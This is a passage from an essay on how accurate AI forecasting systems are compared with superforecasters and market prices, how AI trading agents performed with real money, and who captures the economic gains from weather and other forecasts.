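In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes how much this means. Its main complaint is that AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better.

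The institute says its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. No results appear to be out as of early December. The human score is old, and it comes from 57 questions, which are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, while Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is only 0.0047.

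*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) provides a more recent human baseline from Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. They still took the top four individual places in the latest results. These findings support the institute's conclusion without relying on forecasts from 2024.

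Another objection is that many questions reward access to data more than judgement. The institute accepts this for dataset questions and treats market questions as the better test. Good Judgment replies that some market questions have the same problem, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a forecaster points out that with enough attempts, some AI system will pass the human score by chance. This is a good reason to distrust the top system's exact rank, but a weaker objection to the claim of parity with humans, since several companies' systems reached a similar level.

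The most important objection for a trader is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price. The institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices in its prompts. The superforecasters had the prices too, so the comparison between humans and AI is fair in this respect, but both scores may depend heavily on those prices.

### How much of the score comes from the price

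The institute runs its own baseline models both with and without the market price. According to Dominus, their median score on market questions was 51.5% without the price, barely better than forecasting 50% every time, and 68.1% with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9%.

Dominus then compared 527 forecasters with the market. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 were reliably less accurate than the price and none was reliably more accurate. Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) came closest to beating it.

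According to the analysis, these forecasters failed to beat the market price they received. That price is from ten days before their forecasts are due, but the main test compares them with the price on the due date. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. A forecaster who copied the older price would therefore score about 0.008 worse than the newer price on average, and over enough questions would count as reliably worse than the market.

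Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 69 scored higher than the older price, although Dominus did not test how many of those leads could be luck. If a price that is ten days out of date loses as much accuracy on their questions as on the rest, Cassi's system beat the older price by about 0.030 and the superforecasters beat it by about 0.025. But a system that searches the web may have found a newer price rather than new evidence, and the scores can't show which.

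Cassi's p-value of 0.004 is too low because it isn't corrected for multiple tests. Dominus also argues that no correction is needed because the institute had already singled Cassi out, but the institute did so because Cassi was leading the same leaderboard. Most entries probably add no information to the market price, and it is still uncertain whether the best ones do.

### Two forecasters with the same score

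Matching the market earns nothing, because a forecaster who agrees with the price has no reason to trade. The Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest rate decisions, and Good Judgment reports that the system did as well as the market. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

A forecaster can have the same Brier score as the market price and still add valuable information. Suppose the chance of each event depends on two unrelated facts. Traders know one of them, and a forecaster called Dev knows the other. Each fact is equally likely to raise or lower the chance by 20 percentage points from a starting point of 50%. The price is therefore always 70 or 30 cents, and Dev's forecast is 70% or 30%. A second forecaster, Carla, copies the price.

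Both have a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. On ForecastBench's market questions, both would get an adjusted score of zero.

| Price | Dev's forecast | True chance | Profitable trade | Average gain per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | 70% | 90% | Bet on the event | 20 cents |
| 70 cents | 30% | 50% | Bet against it | 20 cents |
| 30 cents | 70% | 50% | Bet on the event | 20 cents |
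| 30 cents | 30% | 10% | Bet against it | 20 cents |

Carla can never profit. Dev can gain an average of 20 cents per contract before costs, but only if he combines his forecast with the price, which would improve his Brier score to 0.17. If he trusted his forecast alone, he would not trade when his forecast was 70% and the price was 70 cents, although the true chance was 90%. When his forecast was 30% and the price was 70 cents, he would think his edge was 40 points instead of 20, and under Kelly's rule he would bet too much for his wealth to grow.

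Whether forecasters could trade profitably depends on whether combining their forecasts with the market price is more accurate than using the price alone, so a test of whether they beat the price doesn't settle the question.

### What AI adds to the price

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by a group that builds forecasting systems, measures how much LLMs add to market prices on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Leading models improved the average log score by about 0.001, and this did not increase between 2024 and 2026. For a trader, that means wealth growth of about 0.1% per bet, roughly what a two-point edge on a 50-cent contract earns before costs. Kalshi's fees and spreads would take all of it.

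On the same measure, superforecasters score 0.09, or about 9% growth per bet. This figure comes from one round and 56 questions, and is too large to believe as a lasting advantage. Bettors also couldn't have collected much of that growth, because only one of ForecastBench's four sources, Polymarket, trades for real money.

Other evidence suggests a small contribution from AI. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) took forecasts that four older models made without web search and combined them with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods on 4,974 questions. The best model alone had a Brier score 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but the combination's score was 3.35% better (95% interval, 1.8% to 4.9%).

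The models contributed more in thin markets and small crowds, where the existing forecast probably left out more of what was publicly known. Their contribution fell by about half when they were given that forecast before making their own. An investor who wants to use a model to correct the market should therefore get the model's forecast before giving it the price.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a stronger system with a similar result. The system's forecasts were less accurate than prices in liquid markets, but the forecasts and prices combined were more accurate than either alone.

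A newer test is less encouraging. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gave four language models web search results for prediction-market questions from September 2026, with the prices removed. All four did worse than the market on the 144 questions scored so far, and combining their forecasts with the market price was slightly less accurate than using the price alone. The sample is too small to rule out a 3% improvement.

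Tao and colleagues also found that, where the models were furthest behind, public information the models had missed explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading the information they had. Changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models, so better search may be worth more than a better model.

Specialised forecasts can be more accurate than market prices where few traders know the subject. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026), a public flu forecast that combines many models beat market prices on every measure, and adding the prices did not improve it. The study covers only 16 markets, but someone using the flu forecast might have had an advantage over other traders in them.

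### Trading with real money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade without human approval, but could put no more than 15% of their money into any one market.

| Model | Trades | Winning share of bets held to settlement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
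| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | 51.9% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −30.8% |

Trading costs explain some of the losses. The models could only accept existing offers, and they closed most of their positions before settlement, losing the gap between buying and selling prices each time. Zhang and colleagues report that this gap is often 2 to 5 cents. If the odds don't change, a model that buys at 52 cents and sells at 48 loses about 8% of its stake.

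The ranking of the models is much less reliable than the fact that they all lost. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between them to skill rather than luck, but report no significance tests. The six accounts had a total of 700 settled positions. Weather bets made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions, and many of them would have won or lost together. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on February 6, then lost 9% of its account in about five hours on February 11 when several related bets went against it.

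The five models that traded on Polymarket, where they could choose from every market, lost between 0.1% and 2.7% in four weeks. They made only 18 to 155 trades each, so their losses may have been small because they traded less rather than because they forecast better.

The developers of all six models have since replaced them. Zhang and colleagues tested four of the successors on Kalshi in March, but only for three days and with simulated money. One made no trades, and the other three returned between −4.1% and 1.2%. These results are almost no evidence of the models' ability.

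Larger trials in other markets have not found an edge either. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts that traded cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days, and a later group that traded from June to August, mostly with simulated money. Neither group showed any ability to predict price direction. But all the accounts in the first group used the same model, so they amount to far fewer than 3,505 independent tests.

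Short trials also can't rank models well. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a year of trading by one copy of each model was not enough to tell most of them apart.

Some developers describe very different results. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, a startup founder says an AI system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Nobody appears to have audited this claim, and founders who lost money have less reason to talk about their results.

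The claim could still be true. With a ten-point edge on 50-cent contracts and the costs assumed earlier for Kalshi, the claimed result would take about 1,000 successive bets, or five a day. An AI system can search hundreds of small markets for mistakes that no human has time to look for. The founder also said that the system could not repeat the result, because it had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

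### Turning forecasts into bets

A trader's return also depends on which forecasts they bet on and how much they stake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of these choices in *Beyond Forecasting* by applying five betting rules to the same archived forecasts from an AI agent on Polymarket.

| Rule | Bets | Return on stakes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with an apparent edge | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to 3.2% |
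| The same bets, with stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 if the edge is above five points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to 6.8% |
| $10 on forecasts that pass checks on confidence, liquidity and overlap | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to 11.5% |
| The same checks, with a quarter of Kelly's stake | 42 | 15.9% | 3.8% to 30.0% |

Betting more when the agent disagreed more with the market was disastrous because its largest disagreements were often its own mistakes. In one case, the market price implied a 35% chance that oil would stay below $100, while the agent estimated 82%. Under full Kelly betting, the agent would have staked 72.5% of its money on that forecast. Like Dev, a trader should usually treat a large disagreement with the market as partly their own error.

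The last rule's profit is harder to explain, since it also stakes more on larger edges. Kelly's rule may have made money because, for the same edge, it bets a larger share of the trader's wealth on likely events. With a ten-point edge, it bets 50% at a price of 80 cents and 12.5% at 20 cents, so it would have avoided large bets on long shots.

Luck is at least as plausible an explanation for the profit. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that always forecasting 50% would score, and the profit came from only 42 bets, some of them still unsettled. When Wang and colleagues added 90 bets from an earlier version of the agent, equal stakes returned 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to 16.1%. They could not test the Kelly stakes on the larger sample. The study therefore gives little evidence that bet sizing can make poor forecasts profitable, though it gives good evidence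 that bet sizing can ruin a trader.

### Questions without a market

People who need a forecast to make a decision do not have to beat the market. If a market exists, they can read its price for free, so an AI forecast that only matches it adds little. But most questions that matter to a particular business, charity or government department have no market, and hiring a team of superforecasters to answer them costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

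After a group of philanthropists began a project to end respiratory infections, Astral Codex Ten asked an AI system how likely it was that the rate of these infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system estimated a 7% chance, in five minutes and for $8. A rival system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three could share the same error, and the outcome won't be known until 2040.

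Where there is no market price, an AI forecast should be compared with what the user would otherwise have believed. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four older Claude models without web search or market prices. The models' Brier scores were 0.024 to 0.033 better than that of a constant forecast set at the share of events that happened.

That small gain can be worth much more than $8. If organisations with evenly spread cost-loss ratios each stand to lose $100,000, an improvement of 0.03 is worth an average of $1,500 per decision (half the loss times 0.03). Organisations that already know more than the long-run frequency would gain less. The test questions came from Polymarket, and models may be less accurate on subjects that attract no traders.

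Conditional questions are a promising use of AI forecasters because the answers bear directly on decisions. A city might ask how its crime rate would change if it cut police funding. Markets rarely cover such questions, partly because they have to refund every bet if the condition is not met.

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best humans.

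Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show cause and effect. If a bad economy makes an opposition victory more likely, the economy may be worse after such a victory even if the new government did not harm it. The institute is testing whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation in *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay with a single change.

Success on familiar questions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones either. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it then solved one.

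## Who captures the gains

Who captures the gains from a forecast depends largely on what stops others from getting the same forecast or acting on it. An organisation that spends $8 on an AI forecast and makes a decision worth $1,500 more as a result keeps over 99% of the gain. The seller can't charge much more if a rival will answer the same question for about the same price. A hedge fund may keep most of what a forecast earns because nobody else has it.

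| Who gains | How | What protects their share |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Smaller losses or higher output | Being able to act when competitors can't |
| Users' customers | Lower prices and steadier supply | Competition among users |
| Forecast sellers | Fees | Being better than the best free forecast |
| Owners of observations | Sales of data | Data that others can't cheaply collect |
| Forecasting specialists | Pay | Scarce skills |
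| Traders | Profits from mistaken prices | Secrecy, speed and capital |
| Market platforms | Fees on trades | The buyers and sellers already there |

Users without competitors, such as a family preparing its house for a hurricane, need no protection.

### Competing with free forecasts

Public agencies give most weather forecasts away, so most of the value goes to users. A private seller can charge only for what its forecast adds to the free one.

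For the first port in the cost-loss example, warnings that caught 75% of storms were worth $4,500 more per decision than warnings that caught 70%. If a public agency provides the weaker warnings free, a private firm can charge at most $4,500 per decision for the better ones, even though they are worth $58,500 more than no forecast. If a second firm offers equally good warnings, the two will undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of serving one more customer. If the agency's free warnings then become as good, the port has no reason to pay either firm.

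AI makes this outcome more likely because many developers can train similar models on the same public data, and running a trained model costs little. A seller can still charge for reliable delivery, advice, or adapting the forecast to a customer's decisions.

Since 1 October 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has let anyone reuse or resell its real-time forecasts, including those from its AI model, without paying for the information. According to ECMWF's *Open Data Roadmap*, a large subset is free to obtain, while the rest may carry service or delivery charges. In 2024 an ECMWF price list set charges by volume, from €7,000 for 10 to 100 gigabytes to €90,000 for 1,000 to 4,000 gigabytes. Under this kind of pricing, a trading firm that makes millions from the data pays no more than a firm that makes nothing from the same amount, so ECMWF recovers costs without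 taking a share of its users' profits.

ECMWF deliberately made its old free service less useful to people in a hurry. According to Open-Meteo's *ECMWF transitions to open data*, free forecasts used to come two hours late, with fewer variables and on a grid of about 28 km. A two-hour delay matters little to a farmer planning next week's sowing, but a gas trader may miss the whole opportunity. ECMWF could therefore charge users who needed speed and still serve others free. Open-Meteo, which redistributes weather data, now passes on the main forecast at its full 9 km resolution with no added delay, so fewer users have a reason to pay for speed.

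Some customers still pay for delivery. When ECMWF announced the change, it reported that the number of high-volume licensed users had grown by 46% since 2020, even as it made more data free. That growth came before the last restrictions ended, so it doesn't show whether customers will keep paying. *From Licensing to Open Access* (Pidduck, 2026), an account by ECMWF's own staff, describes the early evidence as encouraging but says longer monitoring is needed because contracts usually renew once a year.

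Google DeepMind also combines free and commercial releases. It published the code and trained weights of two earlier weather models, GraphCast and GenCast, though at release the licence for the weights excluded commercial use. It offers forecasts from its newer model, WeatherNext 2, through Google's cloud services. Bloomberg's *DeepMind's Latest AI Weather Model Targets Energy Traders* (2025) reports that the new model came with additional tools for energy traders.

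A cloud company can profit from forecasts without charging for them, because people who use forecasts also need storage and computing. ECMWF says its open data attracts more traffic on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds than on its own systems. Those companies may therefore earn money from public forecasts they did not make.

### Owning the observations

A forecast seller is better protected if it owns measurements that nobody else has. WindBorne Systems keeps about 600 weather balloons in the air, launched from 20 sites around the world. The balloons drift for weeks and take readings in places that satellites and weather stations can't cover, such as the eye of a typhoon. The company feeds these readings into its own AI model, WeatherMesh.

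In August 2026 investors put $37 million into WindBorne at a valuation of $250 million. *WindBorne's AI beats the government's weather forecasts* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's model, WeatherMesh, led public benchmarks, ahead of other leading AI models and governments' physics-based ones. But the article attributes the company's protection from competitors to its own data, since anyone can train a model on public datasets.

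The valuation reflects profits that investors hope for but may never see. Even then, it is only an eighth of the $2 billion that better wind forecasts save in an average hurricane. Most of WindBorne's customers so far are public bodies. The US National Weather Service buys its data, and the Air Force and Navy pay through research partnerships, which include work on models that can run on ships with poor connections. The company is counting on businesses for growth, and Dina thinks selling the forecasts is harder than making them.

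The US government uses WindBorne's readings in its Global Forecast System, which supplies many everyday weather apps, so each reading the company sells to the government can improve the free forecast that its own product has to beat. WindBorne can stay ahead if its model makes better use of the data, but it can then charge only for the improvement over the free forecast. Selling observations may be a safer business than selling forecasts, as long as governments keep buying and nobody finds a cheaper way to collect them.

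A public agency can also destroy a private seller's business by collecting the data itself. *The Economic Value of Remote Sensing of Earth Resources from Space* (Bradford and Kelejian, 1974), a report for NASA on satellite monitoring of crops, names existing sellers of crop information as the group with the most reason to oppose a new government service. The service can still be worth providing, because users may gain far more than the sellers lose.

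### Hedge funds and their weather desks

A trader avoids the problem of selling a forecast by using it in secret. *Weather Prediction Prediction* (Levine, 2026) describes trading commodity derivatives as a particularly lucrative use of skill at predicting the weather. For instance, cold weather raises demand for natural gas, so a fund that foresees a cold spell before other traders do can buy gas contracts while they are still cheap.

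Hedge funds compete for people who can make such forecasts. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that funds hired 23% more weather experts in 2024 than in 2023, and that average pay rose by 18%. The most sought-after received between $750,000 and $1 million, while the median US atmospheric scientist earned about $93,000.

Citadel, a hedge fund firm managing about $66 billion, had around two dozen weather specialists. Its commodities business had made about $4 billion or more a year for three years, largely from natural gas. Paying each specialist $1 million would have cost about $24 million, or 0.6% of one year's $4 billion.

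Forecasts did not necessarily produce the other 99.4%, because Citadel also needed traders who knew the gas market and enough capital to survive large losses. An executive at another trading firm told Bloomberg that applying a good weather forecast to trading is a skill of its own. Economists call such skills and capital complementary assets, because a forecast earns more when combined with them. If these assets are scarcer than good forecasters, their owners will take most of the profit.

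Specialists get a larger share of the gains when several funds want them. Hudson River Trading hired Citadel's head of weather engineering, who had spent more than 20 years there. He could start only after a long gardening leave, during which a departing employee stays away from rival firms. Butcher reports in *Citadel's head of weather engineering landed at HRT* that the new hire is now recruiting a meteorologist at $200,000 to $300,000 plus bonuses. Some funds also make scientists sign agreements not to publish their findings. Gardening leave and these agreements protect a fund's profits by slowing the spread of its methods. In the model of competing traders described earlier, a single rival with the same information cost the first trader more than half its profit.

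Traders can also profit from public forecasts by using them faster or interpreting them better than others do. Bloomberg's *A New AI Weather Model Is Already Changing How Energy Is Traded* describes traders across Europe refreshing their browsers each morning for the new ECMWF forecast. ECMWF's AI model can produce a raw forecast in three minutes, compared with 30 for the conventional one. The head of InCommodities, a Danish trading firm, said more frequent updates improved its predictions and helped it distribute energy better. If so, electricity users get some of the benefit, because traders help move power to where it is scarce.

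A supplier that sells the same forecast to every trader may profit even if the forecast gives none of them an advantage over the others. Each trader still has to buy it, because trading without it against better-informed rivals would lose money.

Market platforms earn money from trading without having to forecast anything. A few accounts took most of the trading profits on Polymarket, but an exchange that charges fees collects them whoever turns out to be right. Kalshi's former fee of 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract would have taken 35% of a trader's five-cent edge. A new exchange could charge less, but traders have little reason to move until enough others are there to trade with, which protects the existing platform's income.

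### When everyone acts on the same forecast

Users who compete with one another may not keep their gains for long. The electricity supplier in the earlier example can keep its savings from better forecasts while its rivals still have poor forecasts. Once its rivals have good forecasts too, competition for customers should push bills down.

Farmers can even lose money from a better forecast. Suppose each farmer in a country grows 100 tonnes of grain and sells it at $200 a tonne. A forecast helps all of them sow at the right time, which raises yields by 10% at no extra cost. The larger harvest lowers the price by an amount that depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases change when the price rises by 1%.

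| Demand for grain | New price per tonne | Gain to each farmer | Gain to consumers, per farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| World market keeps the price fixed | $200 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Elasticity of −2 | $191 | $976 | $976 |
| Elasticity of −0.5 | $165 | −$1,818 | $3,636 |

In the last case, buyers need a large price cut before they will take the extra grain, so farmers earn less from the bigger harvest. They would all be better off if nobody had the forecast. Yet each farmer would pay up to $1,653 for it, because everyone else's extra grain lowers the price anyway, and the forecast gives each farmer ten more tonnes to sell. A survey of what farmers would pay could therefore suggest a large benefit to farmers when the forecast had reduced their earnings as a group.

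The monsoon trial in Telangana could not have detected an effect on crop prices, because farmers in 100 villages grow too little to change them. The AI forecasts that India sent to 38 million farmers could change prices if enough farmers responded, although foreign trade and government price support would limit the change. Farmers keep more of the gain when a forecast saves them money without raising output, for example by helping them avoid spreading fertiliser just before heavy rain.

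Bradford and Kelejian studied another way that gains pass through prices. Firms that store wheat decide how much to sell now and how much to keep. If they expect a poor harvest, they keep more, which raises the price now and lowers it later. People eat a little less wheat while it is plentiful and have more when it is scarce and each bushel is worth more to them.

For example, suppose that without a warning, people would consume 100 million bushels this season at $5 each and 60 million next season at $7. Each extra million bushels that firms store raises this season's price by 5 cents and lowers next season's by the same amount. Storage costs nothing.

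| Who has the warning | Extra wheat stored | Profit from storing it | Total gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 10 million bushels | $10 million | $15 million |
| Many competing firms | 20 million bushels | none | $20 million |

The lone firm stops at 10 million bushels because storing more would shrink the price gap it profits from. Competing firms keep storing wheat until it costs $6 in both seasons, which leaves them no profit. The total gain is then larger, and all of it goes to the people who sell wheat to the storage firms and the people who buy it from them. Bradford and Kelejian identify these groups as farmers and consumers, although millers and bakers may keep some of the gain if they face little competition.

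For the United States, they estimated that errors in measuring the wheat crop cost the economy about $15 million a year in 1973 dollars. Halving the errors would save $11.4 million, about three quarters of the loss, which is the same share as for the electricity supplier. The estimate assumes a demand elasticity of −0.5. With an elasticity of −0.1, the benefit would be five times as large, because a mistake about how much to store would cause much bigger price swings.

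Bradford and Kelejian called their figures illustrative because they could not find adequate data on the size of the measurement errors. They also left out gains from better planting decisions, which they expected to be smaller. Their preliminary work suggested that getting crop information a month sooner might be worth as much as removing every measurement error, so faster information could be as valuable to the public as it is to a trader.

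*The Value of Information for Crop Forecasting in a Market System* (1977) developed the theory. *The Value of Information for Crop Forecasting with Bayesian Speculators* (1978) valued better information by its effect on consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid.

A forecast that benefits the public as a whole can still hurt particular people when it is released. A grain owner who planned to sell on Monday loses money if the government announces on Sunday that the harvest will be large. Whoever would have bought the grain at the old price gains the same amount. If an insider learns the news on Friday and sells that day, Friday's buyers suffer the loss instead. Releasing the news to everyone while the market is closed prevents this, which is one reason the timing of official crop reports matters.

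### Do innovators keep only 2%?

The economist William Nordhaus found that innovators generally keep very little of the benefit they create. His *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) estimates innovators' profits for US business as a whole and for major industries. The best-known figure from this work is that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total gain.

Nordhaus treats an innovation as a cut in production costs. The innovator keeps part of the saving by charging more than the new cost, and buyers receive the rest through lower prices. Nobody records this profit separately, so he infers it from how productivity, prices and profits moved together in the United States from 1948 to 2001. He estimates that the innovator initially keeps about 7% of the saving and assumes this share shrinks by around 20% a year as competitors catch up.

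These two numbers produce a small total. If people discount future gains at 9% a year and the cost saving lasts forever, the innovator's share of its present value is:

0.07 × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.20) = 2.2%

The innovator's gain depends heavily on how fast its share declines. An innovator that kept the entire saving at first, but whose share then shrank by 20% a year, would capture only 31% of the total.

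The 2.2% is an average for the whole economy, and it could be wrong if Nordhaus misjudged which profits came from innovation. It is also weak evidence about free services, whose benefits hardly appear in the productivity statistics. Better hurricane wind forecasts are worth about $3.5 billion a year by the earlier estimate, and 2.2% of that would be $77 million. The public agencies that produced much of the improvement collected almost nothing from users, because they gave the forecasts away.

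Firms that sell forecasts probably capture about the same share of the gains as other innovators, or less. They compete with free public products, and their customers may struggle to tell a good forecast from a bad one. Observations that competitors lack could raise a firm's share, as WindBorne's investors hope.

The 2% figure is a reasonable first guess for a company that sells forecasts, but not for one that trades on them, for two reasons. First, a company that invents a better engine usually has to sell it, which lets competitors take it apart, while a fund can profit from a better forecasting model without showing it to anyone. Its trades reveal some of what it knows, but not how the model works. Second, trading profit need not be a share of any social gain. The lone wheat firm kept two thirds of the benefit from its warning, and the coffee trader in the first section made $1 million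 from a forecast whose social value was roughly zero.

### Who misses out

Free data helps most where people can turn it into a usable forecast. The Climate Centre's *Early warnings for all a step closer after key vote* (2024) reports that ECMWF's member states agreed that year to waive service charges for national weather services and humanitarian organisations that use its best data non-commercially. This removes one cost for poorer countries, where short-range forecasts can be worse than week-ahead forecasts in rich ones. Poorer countries still need staff to adapt the forecasts to local conditions and a way to reach farmers.

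AI could make weather forecasting much cheaper. Aitken and colleagues think it could benefit hundreds of millions of farmers who lack forecasts of the weather that matters most to them, but they worry that governments and charities often can't judge the forecasts they buy.

Suppose a good forecast costs $6 per farmer to produce and is worth $10 to each, while a bad one costs $1 and is worth nothing. An official who can't tell them apart, and expects half the forecasts on offer to be good, will pay at most $5 per farmer. That doesn't cover the cost of a good forecast, so only bad ones remain on sale. Each farmer then misses a $4 gain that a trustworthy test of forecast quality would have made possible.

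A forecast can also score well on a measure that matters little to the people using it. Aitken and colleagues describe a model that predicts rainfall amounts well on average but shows light rain on many dry days. It predicts more than twice as many wet days as occur, so farmers who need dry weather to harvest see few chances in the forecast. Forecasts for individual farms can look precise even when no local measurements exist to check them. Farmers who lose a crop after following a bad forecast may also ignore a good one later.

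Aitken and colleagues propose common standards that would require producers to compare their forecasts with free alternatives, report false alarms, and test whether farmers understand the messages. If buyers trusted certification under these standards, good producers could charge enough to stay in business. But expensive certification could exclude the small developers that AI has brought into the market.

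Other people receive a good forecast but can't afford to act on it. Suppose two farmers could each spend $100 to prevent a $1,000 loss from a flood. One has the cash, so protection is worthwhile when the chance of a flood is above 10%. The other has to borrow the $100 and repay $150, which raises the threshold to 15%. If the forecast chance is 12%, the first farmer protects the crop and gains an average of $20, while the second does nothing. A farmer who has no cash and can't borrow gets no benefit at any probability. Cheap credit could increase the value of a forecast to poor farmers more than another gain in accuracy would.

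People who can't use a forecast may be worse off than if nobody had it. In the grain example with an elasticity of −0.5, a farmer without the forecast still grows 100 tonnes but sells them at $165 a tonne instead of $200, and so earns about $3,470 less. Poor households that buy more grain than they sell would gain from the same fall in price, even if they never saw the forecast.

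## Whether profit leads to the right amount of investment in predictive AI

People who invest in forecasting count only the gains they expect to keep. A weather company has no reason to count most of what farmers gain from its model, and a trading firm has no reason to count what other traders lose to it. Profit can therefore lead to too little investment in weather forecasting and too much in forecasting for trading.

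### When to stop spending

An investor should keep spending on accuracy until the next dollar would add only one dollar of profit. Suppose a gas-trading firm can buy up to four upgrades to its forecasting model at $1 million each, and that they would add $3 million, $1.8 million, $1.1 million and $0.7 million to the value of its future profits. The firm should buy only the first three because the fourth would lose $300,000, even though all four together would return $6.6 million on $4 million.

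Deciding on upgrades one at a time works only if each adds less value than the one before. If the first small gains are worth nothing, as they were to the second port, the investor has to compare spending nothing with spending enough to pass the threshold.

The value of an upgrade also depends on how long its profits last. Suppose an improvement starts by earning P a year, the profit shrinks at a rate d, and the investor discounts future money at a rate r. Profit earned t years from now is then worth P × e^(−(r + d)t) a year today, and adding this up over all future years gives:

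value = P/(r + d)

If the profit halves every h years, d is 0.693/h. The table uses a discount rate of 10%.

| Time for the profit to halve | Value per $1 million of initial yearly profit | Initial yearly profit that justifies spending $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | $0.67 million | $1.49 million |
| Two years | $2.2 million | $0.45 million |
| Ten years | $5.9 million | $0.17 million |
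| Never | $10 million | $0.10 million |

Interest rates barely matter to a trading firm whose signals fade quickly. Halving the discount rate to 5% would double the value of a permanent gain but add only 3% to the value of one that halves every six months. Delay matters much more. If rivals are catching up while the firm builds its model, a firm that finishes six months late loses about half the value of such a short-lived gain.

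### When private and social returns differ

Suppose a company could spend $3 million on a frost forecast that would save growers $1 million a year permanently. Even if the company could charge them the full $1 million at first, rivals would copy the forecast and halve the company's profit every two years. The forecast would be worth $10 million to everyone together but only $2.2 million to the company, so it would not build the forecast.

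Suppose a fund could spend $3 million on a trading model that earns $2 million a year at first, with the profit again halving every two years. The model is worth $4.5 million to the fund, so the fund builds it. If all the profit comes from other traders and the trades change nothing else, society is $3 million worse off.

Economists had long worried about the first problem. Hirshleifer drew attention to the second in 1971 by distinguishing foreknowledge from discovery. Tomorrow's weather is foreknowledge because everyone will soon learn it anyway, while the properties of a new alloy are a discovery because nobody learns them without research. Foreknowledge can benefit society only if it changes what people do before the event.

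A trader with secret foreknowledge may have no reason to make a useful change, even when one is possible. In an example that uses Hirshleifer's numbers, each farmer has one bag of seed. It yields 25 sacks of corn if planted on a hillside in a wet year, 24 if planted in a valley in a dry year, and nothing otherwise. Buyers will pay 30 cents today for a sack they receive only if the year is wet, and 50 cents for one they receive only if it is dry. Farmers can sell a valley crop in advance for $12 and a hillside crop for $7.50, so they all plant in the valley.

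A farmer who secretly learns that the year will be wet still does best by planting the valley, because the farmer can sell that crop for $12 before others learn it will fail, and buy 40 sacks of wet-year corn with the money. Planting the hillside would produce only 25 sacks. The forecast makes the farmer richer without producing any more corn. If everyone learned the news before planting, the price of dry-year corn would fall to zero, and every farmer would plant the hillside and harvest 25 sacks.

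After buying the wet-year corn, the farmer has a reason to publish the forecast, because the news raises the corn's price. If the forecast comes out early enough, other farmers can still change their planting. Hirshleifer therefore concluded that when production can respond to information, there "may or may not" be too much private investment in that information.

He thought disagreement could add to the waste. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to run, and learning which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 in bets would not pay for the whole race. But several owners would share the cost if each was sure their own horse was the fastest. Trading firms that each believe they have the best model could likewise spend more in total than they can win.

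Private investment is more likely to be about right when a firm uses forecasts to improve its own production. In *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) study competitive firms that do this and can also sell each other data. In the basic model, the firms' choices are efficient, even though many firms can use the same data at once. The firms trade too much data only when the model includes harm to others. A shop that forecasts sales to avoid ordering goods nobody wants is close to the basic case, because it pays for the forecast and keeps most of the saving.

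### Why some trading profit has to remain

If market prices already reflected everything that anyone could learn, nobody could profit from research. Traders would stop paying for it, and prices would no longer reflect what it could have revealed. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices must leave out enough information to reward the people who collect it.

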